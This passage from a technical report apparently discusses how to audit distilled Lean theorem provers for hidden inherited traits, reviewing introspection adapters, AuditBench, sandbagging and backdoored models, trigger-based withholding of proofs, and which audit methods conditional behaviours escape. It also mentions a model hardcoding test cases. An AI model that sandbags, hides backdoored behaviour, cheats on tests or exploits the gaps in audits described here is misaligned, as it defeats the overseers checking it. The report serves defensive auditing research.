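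An adapter trained to report the three-digit trigger code got none of 100 test cases right in any of five models. The researchers suggest that working backwards from a trigger detector to its trigger may be inherently harder than reporting the behaviour. An adapter might likewise reveal that a prover withholds proofs, but not which ones.

The adapter also failed on kinds of change it had not been trained on. In another setting, each copy had learned a set of news stories, and the adapter had to supply the headline.

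| Adapter trained on | Model | Score on hidden topics | Score on news stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Hidden topics | Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News stories | Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| News stories | Gemma3-4B | 1.16 | 4.56 |

In the wrong setting, scores with an adapter are about the same as scores without one, so an adapter trained on chat models with favourite topics would probably produce no useful information about a prover.

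In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a much wider range of behaviours, including backdoors, harmful roles and sandbagging. They also trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones. They then gave it to an AI agent investigating AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

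Shenoy and colleagues also tried an adapter on the two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. The gap is encouraging, but the responses did not identify what either model was actually doing. The researchers warn that their adapters often wrongly report behaviours from the training set, so an auditor would have to ask the suspect model and its controls the same questions and look only at the difference. Small provers may also be harder to read, since accuracy on held-out behaviours was 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 14 billion.

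The reading may also depend on how the developer fine-tuned the prover. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) raises the possibility that an introspection adapter relies on late layers and could therefore miss a behaviour whose training left those layers unchanged.

To build an adapter for provers, the auditor would have to train many provers from the same base model, each with a different known trait, and label each one. In Goel and colleagues' hidden-topic test, the adapter scored 3.24 when trained on 72 examples and 4.17 when trained on 291. Each example cost about two cents because it was a rank-1 update trained on 270 questions and answers. Several hundred provers would cost far more, even if the auditor used small LoRA students and a few thousand proofs for each.

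### Full-weight updates

Goel and colleagues trained their adapter only on rank-1 updates, and it still scored between 4.54 and 4.88 on LoRA updates of ranks up to 64. On full-weight updates, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. These were still small changes made with a few hundred examples. A prover's full update comes from far more training, and these results don't show that an adapter could read it.

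It is also unclear how often full fine-tuning leaves an inherited trait in the weight change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer falls steadily from LoRA rank 1 to rank 256 when the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples transferred nothing. Nief and colleagues had found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks. The results may differ because of how the learning rate was tuned, since low ranks need larger learning rates.

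Full fine-tuning may transfer a trait if the student trains on more data. Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned students on 10,000 examples with AdamW, the usual training algorithm, and found no transfer at any of eight learning rates. With plain gradient descent, a simpler algorithm, the trait transferred, though more weakly than under LoRA. They also cite work by Feng in which full fine-tuning transferred a trait only with far more data. Amjith and colleagues fully fine-tuned two cat students on 100,000 number sequences. An image generator produced cats 21 percentage points more often with these students than with the original model. Provers often train on tens or hundreds of thousands of proofs, each much longer than a row of numbers, so an auditor shouldn't clear a prover just because its developer trained all the weights.

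### Regaining answers in English

Heavy training on Lean may hide a prover's other abilities without erasing them. The best evidence comes from Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained from the chat model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million formal examples. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well both models could call external tools when told to. The base model got 89.4% of a standard test right, and the prover got almost none.

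Training on just 100 examples restored the prover's ability to call tools to 83.8%. In each example, a model searched Mathlib with queries in ordinary language and then wrote a Lean proof. None of the examples resembled the general-purpose tools in the test, so the prover probably still had most of the ability before this training. Calling a tool is much simpler than holding a conversation, but the result makes it more plausible that a little training could restore conversation too.

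This does not remove the objection that the new training changes the model under audit. The search queries in those 100 examples came from Qwen3-32B, so a prover trained on them might partly be imitating its base model. An auditor who tried this should give the suspect and its control the same examples and compare their answers.

The auditor can avoid new training by adding a reduced version of the prover's update to the base model:

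θ(s) = θ_base + s(θ_prover − θ_base).

Adding s times the change in weights to the base model gives the base model itself at s = 0 and the prover at s = 1. A model somewhere in between may still answer questions and already show some of the trait. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of scaling as standard, and explains that combining updates depends on the models sharing a pretrained ancestor and staying in the same region of low error. A prover trained on billions of tokens of Lean may have left that region, in which case the models in between could be worse than either the base model or the prover.

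Some provers start from a pretrained model that never learned to chat. *Chat Vector* (2023) offers a way around this: take the difference between the chat version of a model and its pretrained version, and add it to another model from the same ancestor. Applied to a prover with a reduced update, this gives

θ_pretrained + sΔ + (θ_chat − θ_pretrained) = θ_chat + sΔ,

where Δ is the prover's update. The auditor is simply adding part of the prover's update to the chat model. This could work for the daVinci-Prover students if a chat version of their Qwen base model is available.

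Chung and colleagues blended Goedel-Prover-V2 with Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%, following a curved path between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. As the base model's share rose, the blend regained the ability to call tools and got worse at proving theorems. They wanted one model that could do both, but blending didn't produce one. An auditor doesn't need the blend to prove theorems, but a blend that has lost most of the prover's skill may also have lost most of its trait.

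The trait could be faint when s is small. Suppose the base model names the owl as its favourite animal in 1% of answers, and the prover's full update would raise the log-odds of that answer by 3, which brings the rate to about 17%. If the effect shrinks in proportion to s, then at s = 0.3 the log-odds rise by only 0.9 and the rate is 2.4%. In 100 answers, the auditor would expect about two owls from the suspect and one from a control that still has a 1% rate. In 5,000 answers, the counts would be about 121 and 50, a clear difference between these two models. Reading the probability of "owl" directly would be more efficient than sampling answers. The auditor should test every suspect and control at the same value of s.

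An inherited trait can depend on context, so the auditor should also repeat the questions with the prover's usual instruction and import lines in front of them, even though those lines look out of place in a conversation.

The same approach could make the other methods more useful for provers. An auditor could add increasing amounts of the direction û from STIFLE to the base model and watch for a topic that keeps appearing in unrelated answers. An introspection adapter could also run on the base model with a reduced update, so that the adapter would not have to restore English by itself. If Blank and colleagues are right that a simple preference behaves like a steering vector, the preference might survive the scaling fairly well, since a smaller vector still points in the same direction. A behaviour that depends on a trigger might disappear if the model no longer responds to the trigger under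 the reduced update.

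## Testing the audit on planted traits and judging a clean result

If every test described so far finds nothing in a prover, either the prover has no inherited trait or it has one the tests can't detect. To measure how often the tests miss a trait, an auditor has to run them on provers with known traits. Nobody appears to have done this with Lean provers, so the design below borrows from trials on other models.

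### A blind trial

One team trains perhaps 20 provers with planted traits and 20 clean ones. The auditors receive all 40 under code names, without knowing how many are clean, and run the whole procedure on each. For every prover, they give a probability that it has a trait and say what they think the trait is. Both teams agree beforehand how high the probability must be to count as a positive result. The audit's sensitivity is the share of planted provers that test positive, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean provers that do.

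The largest precedent is TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that tested backdoor detectors on models the detectors' developers had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean models often have "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses learned from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. This makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. A prover trial therefore needs clean provers with realistic flaws, and some with harmless oddities like those Taylor and colleagues gave their decoys. Detectors that worked on images also needed a lot of rework for language, so a trial on chat models can't replace one on provers.

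The trial should cover the whole procedure because an auditor can misread the evidence even when a tool produces the right evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent various tools for investigating their 56 models. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A tool that reads activations picked out features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating. The researchers also set aside 12 models for tuning their tools. Auditors of provers need a separate practice set too, or they will tune their thresholds on the same provers they use to test those thresholds.

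### Planting the traits

A lemma preference is probably the easiest trait to plant. For example, the planters fine-tune a teacher to favour lemmas about finite sets, then train the student only on proofs that don't cite any of those lemmas. If the student still favours them, it can't have picked up the preference by copying proofs that cite them.

Failure on one class of theorems takes more care to plant. The planters train a teacher to leave theorems about modular exponentiation unproved, and they keep that class out of the training data of both the planted student and its clean counterpart. If only the planted student's data lacked these proofs, their absence alone could explain its weakness.

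For a triggered behaviour, the teacher could write `sorry` whenever a hypothesis is called `hkey` and prove the same theorem when the hypothesis has any other name. The student's training data would never contain `hkey`, just as the number sequences that passed on the French backdoor contained no names.

Training the students directly on examples of the trait would probably make the audit look better than it is, though it would be much simpler. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that narrow training leaves artificially strong traces, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trait. The planting method also matters a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it, and 22.2% on models that had learned it from example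 conversations. The second group had also received stronger training against confessing. On that group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with ordinary chat. An audit that finds directly trained traits might do just as badly on distilled ones.

Distillation may fail to plant a trait, since no one has shown that traits can pass through Lean proofs. The planters could start with the easiest conditions, in which the student shares the teacher's base model and is trained to match its probabilities, then move to training on the text of accepted proofs. If a trait doesn't pass under the easiest conditions, the auditor has some reason to think the risk is small.

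The planters should also use what they know of the trait to check whether each student shows it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, filtered the AuditBench models by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour and kept seven. Distilled traits vary even more, as they did in the three French-speaking students. A student that shows no trace of the trait shouldn't count as a miss, and sensitivity is more informative when the planters report it separately for weak and strong traits.

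Scoring has to allow for near misses. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* reports that training raised some other trait more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 evaluations. In 508 of those 678, a trait from the same group as the teacher's rose more than the teacher's own. If the planters intended a preference for lemmas about finite sets and the auditors report a preference for lemmas about finite sums, that should probably count as a detection.

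### Traits that pass through the output vocabulary

Which traits the audit misses may depend on how they reached the student. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) looks for the carrier, the part of the network whose removal stops the transfer. The carrier differs between traits.

The first experiments used traits tied to a single token. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to give a word such as "seven" a high probability everywhere, then trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, leaving "seven" out of the calculation. The student's probability of writing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 in Pythia-410M, and to 0.62 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

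This happens because of the model's last layer, which stores a row of numbers wᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. The token's score is wᵢ · h, where h is the final activation, so the scores of tokens with similar rows rise and fall together. Suppose the rows for "seven" and "eight" both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. If training moves h by 2 units along the row for "eight", the score of "eight" rises by 2 and the score of "seven" by 1.2, even though "seven" never appeared in the training data.

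Several interventions support this account. When Madl edited the row for the trait's token to be at right angles to its closest neighbours, the probability fell below 0.001. The same edit against random directions had no effect. Leaving the 100 nearest tokens out of the training loss cut the transfer from 0.49 to 0.03, while leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. Madl also trained students without a trait-bearing teacher by raising the target probabilities of the neighbours, and this raised the probability of the omitted token to as much as 0.13.

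This kind of trait also passes between separately trained models. A student built from RedPajama-3B reached 0.58 after learning from a Pythia teacher, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. RedPajama and Pythia use the same tokenizer, and their vocabularies have similar geometry. When the tokenizers differed, Madl had to fit a map between the two vocabularies, which recovered about 41% of the transfer.

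The effect is much smaller in more realistic data. The gain was 0.15 on natural text with the token deleted. On number sequences from a teacher with a favourite digit, the digit's probability reached only 0.017, though still about 110 times its starting value.

### Traits that pass through the network body

The result for sycophancy was different. Madl trained a Gemma-3-1B teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true. The score was the change in agreement with false claims minus the change for true ones, so saying "yes" more often to all claims would not raise it. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities on prompts that contained claims, but the loss excluded words like "yes" and "wrong". It acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect (range 0.60 to 0.67 over three runs).

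Also leaving out the neighbours of those words reduced this only slightly, to 0.59, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the token trait. Training only the output layer transferred 0.08, or 0.21 with longer training, while training only the rest of the network (the body) transferred 0.66. Madl also swapped parts between the student and the original model. The student's body with the original output layer kept all of the sycophancy, and the reverse combination had almost none. The swap isn't decisive, because a token trait also survived when only the body came from the student. The contrast in the neighbour experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of trait have different carriers.

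The sycophancy result also held in a second model family and for the opposite habit, contradicting the user. But the training prompts always contained factual claims, so the data was related to the trait, unlike the numbers that transmitted a preference for owls.

### What Madl's audits caught

Token traits were easy to find after training. Madl trained 30 clean students and recorded the most abnormally raised token in each. A suspect tested positive if its most raised token stood out more than the clean students' did. In 99.9% of random pairs of one student with a trait and one without, the most raised token stood out more in the student with the trait. The false-alarm rate was 6.7%, equivalent to two clean students in 30. In most cases the trait's token was among the five most raised, and editing its row then removed the trait.

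Conditional behaviours escaped four kinds of audit:

- **A check before training.** Madl measured the cosine between the student's first update and the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. In a small digit classifier this predicted transfer almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95). For sycophancy it was about 0.06 and hardly varied between datasets that transferred different amounts.
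- **The scan for raised tokens.** It gave a positive result for the sycophantic student, but editing the tokens it flagged left the behaviour unchanged.
- **Active tests.** Storing weights at reduced precision during training cut token transfer from 0.51 to 0.04, so Madl tried to expose sycophancy by comparing the two precisions. It barely changed. Another test used a backdoor that made a model comply with restricted requests when it saw a secret token. A soft prompt optimised to produce compliance without the token worked less well on the backdoored Gemma student (0.31) than on clean ones (0.78).
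- **A general block.** Flattening the geometry of the whole output vocabulary ruined the model before it removed even a token trait, and it wouldn't touch a trait in the body.

It is fairer to say that none of the four methods identified or removed the behaviour than that it "escaped" them. "Escaped" is slightly too strong for the scan, which raised an alarm for the suspect and not for its controls. An alarm like that is useful to an auditor even without an explanation. The word doesn't suit the block either, because the block is meant as a repair, not a detection method.

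Kane and colleagues have since tested elicitation by fine-tuning, which Madl didn't try. They trained a small part of each model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour, hidden behind a trigger, learned to show it everywhere faster than a clean model did. The trigger for all five hidden behaviours they tested was a system prompt suggesting that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the five models from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished all five without using the trigger.

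An auditor could apply this to a prover by training copies of the suspect and its control to write `sorry` on ordinary theorems, then comparing how quickly each learns to do it. The method worked least well on "laziness", or leaving part of a task undone, which is the tested behaviour closest to withholding proofs. All five models struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it, and that model's gap from the control was widest only when 10% to 50% of the parameters were trainable. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

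### Lemma names and triggered failures

Madl's experiments involved no provers, so what follows is inference. A lemma's name is made of tokens, so a preference for the lemma could pass from teacher to student through the output vocabulary. Deleting every proof that cites the lemma would then not be enough, because proofs citing lemmas with similar names could still strengthen the preference. Using a teacher from another model family would not rule this out, at least if the two models share a tokenizer. But `Nat.add_comm` usually takes several tokens, and Madl found that only the first token of such names transferred. A student might therefore favour everything that begins with `Nat`, which the token scan should find fairly easily.

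Favouring a lemma only in certain proof states and failing on a trigger are both conditional behaviours, so they would more likely pass through the body. The kernel filter resembles Madl's set-up for sycophancy, because it removes every `sorry` from the training data but keeps any theorems of the affected class that the teacher did prove. However, Madl's student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, and a student trained only on the text of accepted proofs should inherit less. The planted provers should include many triggered failures, since these are the most harmful traits and the ones the audit is most likely to miss.

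### How much a perfect score proves

If the auditors catch all 20 planted provers, the true miss rate could still be well above zero. With a miss rate of m, the chance of no misses in n independent provers is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14%.

One miss in 20 raises the limit to about 22%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 planted provers and no misses.

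Treating the 20 provers as independent probably makes the limit too low. Suppose there are five students for each of four traits, and the audit either catches a trait in all five or misses it in all five. The trial then amounts to four observations, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. Using five traits with four students each would lower the limit slightly, and using 20 different traits would lower it further.

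The auditors should treat false-alarm rates the same way. Madl's two false alarms in 30 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. They should also measure the rate for the whole audit, because seven independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would flag 30% of clean provers on at least one test.

A good score in the trial doesn't guarantee that the tests work on the delivered prover. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which audits a different property of sequence models, accepts a clean verdict only if the same loaded model also passes a test with inserted faults. Without that rule, it would have reported three false clean verdicts on models whose loaded state was defective. The equivalent for a prover is to train a known trait into a copy of it and confirm that the audit finds the trait. Direct training is enough here because the only purpose is to check that the tests work.

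### From a result to a probability

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the suspect has an inherited trait, and the trial gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trait after a positive result is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64,

and after a clean result it is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.023.

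A clean result thus cuts the probability from 10% to 2.3%, but only for traits like the planted ones. If the audit's sensitivity to a trait nobody foresaw is 10%, a clean result only lowers the probability from 10% to 9.5%.

| Probability before the audit | After a positive result | After a clean result, 80% sensitivity | After a clean result, 10% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
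| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% | 29% |

The auditor doesn't know which column applies. If half of the initial 10% belongs to foreseen traits and half to unforeseen ones, a clean result lowers the total to 6%, about four-fifths of which comes from unforeseen traits. To estimate the audit's sensitivity to unforeseen traits, the planters could include a few that the auditors didn't help choose and have never practised on.

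The starting probability is a judgement, since nobody has counted inherited traits in real provers. It should be higher if the prover was trained with LoRA on proofs from its own base model, and lower if it was fully fine-tuned on proofs from another model family. The chance that a positive result reflects a real trait also depends on the false-alarm rate. With a starting probability of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, that chance is only 31%.

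### The order of tests

It makes sense to start with tests that need little access and computing, and to ask for more access as the audit goes on.

| Access | Tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which model wrote the data at each stage; whether it shares the prover's base; which axioms the training proofs use | Reading, and recompiling proofs |
| Prover's output | Success rates by class of theorem; reworded theorems; attempts to exploit the checker | Many proof attempts |
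| Token probabilities | Scores for known proofs; lemma choices at fixed proof states; the scan for raised tokens | Little computing |
| Weights of the prover and its base | Activation directions; the weight lens; fine-tuning on one proof or on examples of withholding | Short training runs |
| Training recipe and teacher | Clean-data controls; STIFLE; the planted provers | Many longer training runs |

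The tests in the middle rows take more work than they appear to. The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* needs no training data, but like nearly every other test, it needs clean students for comparison. If the developer will share the recipe, the auditor should start training controls at once and run the output tests in the meantime.

A clean result from the quick tests isn't a reason to stop. In TrojAI, statistical analysis of weights was quick and worked best on small models with reference models to compare against, but it was less effective on large ones. Searching for the trigger took far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

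### When the tests disagree

Tests that look at different carriers should sometimes disagree. The scan could flag a prover with a token trait even though it proves every theorem its control can prove. It could also miss a prover with a triggered failure that can't prove some of those theorems. A majority vote would discard the result of the test suited to the trait.

The auditor can use the trial to interpret conflicting results. Suppose the activation test is positive for the suspect and every test of its output is clean. If that pattern occurred in 6 of the 20 planted provers and 2 of the 20 clean ones, it is three times as common among planted provers. A 10% starting probability that the suspect has the trait, or odds of 1 to 9, then rises to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. The ratio is very rough with counts this small, but it is a better guide than the auditor's impression of which test is more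 trustworthy. In the auditing game, the blue team's probes pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough.

A disagreement between tests also suggests what to test next. If the activation difference is concentrated in theorems about encryption, the auditor can run many more proof attempts on that class. If the prover actually tries to exploit the checker, the auditor doesn't need to weigh that against other tests, because users have to deal with the behavior whether or not the prover inherited it from its teacher.

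### After a positive result

The auditor should first repeat the positive test on new theorems and, if possible, on a new pair of students. Meanwhile nobody should train another model on the prover's output. Proofs that passed a strict checker remain valid, so users can keep them. But users can't rely on the prover's failures, so they should give the unproved theorems to an unrelated prover.

Repairing the prover can sometimes be easy. Editing one row of the output layer removed Madl's token traits with almost no downside, but it requires knowing the token. For a trait found with STIFLE, Egan and colleagues suggest building a test for the trait, then subtracting just enough of the estimated direction that the test no longer detects it. This shows only that the prover now passes that test. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming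 the model, and Madl found no repair for traits in the body.

Retraining from another teacher is safer. The developer should go back to the original base model, since the suspect prover's weights already contain the trait, and replace the old teacher's data at every stage of training. The new teacher should come from a different model family, preferably with a different tokenizer. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting skill didn't transfer to a different base model, but Madl's token traits did, so the new prover needs its own audit. If that audit still finds the trait, the developer should check the base model next.

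Auditing repeated attempts makes it more likely that a prover with the trait will pass. Suppose the audit misses 20% of provers with a trait, and the developer keeps retraining until one passes. If every attempt still has the trait and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The developer and auditor should agree in advance that the developer will report every attempt and the auditor will reserve some tests and theorems for the final one.
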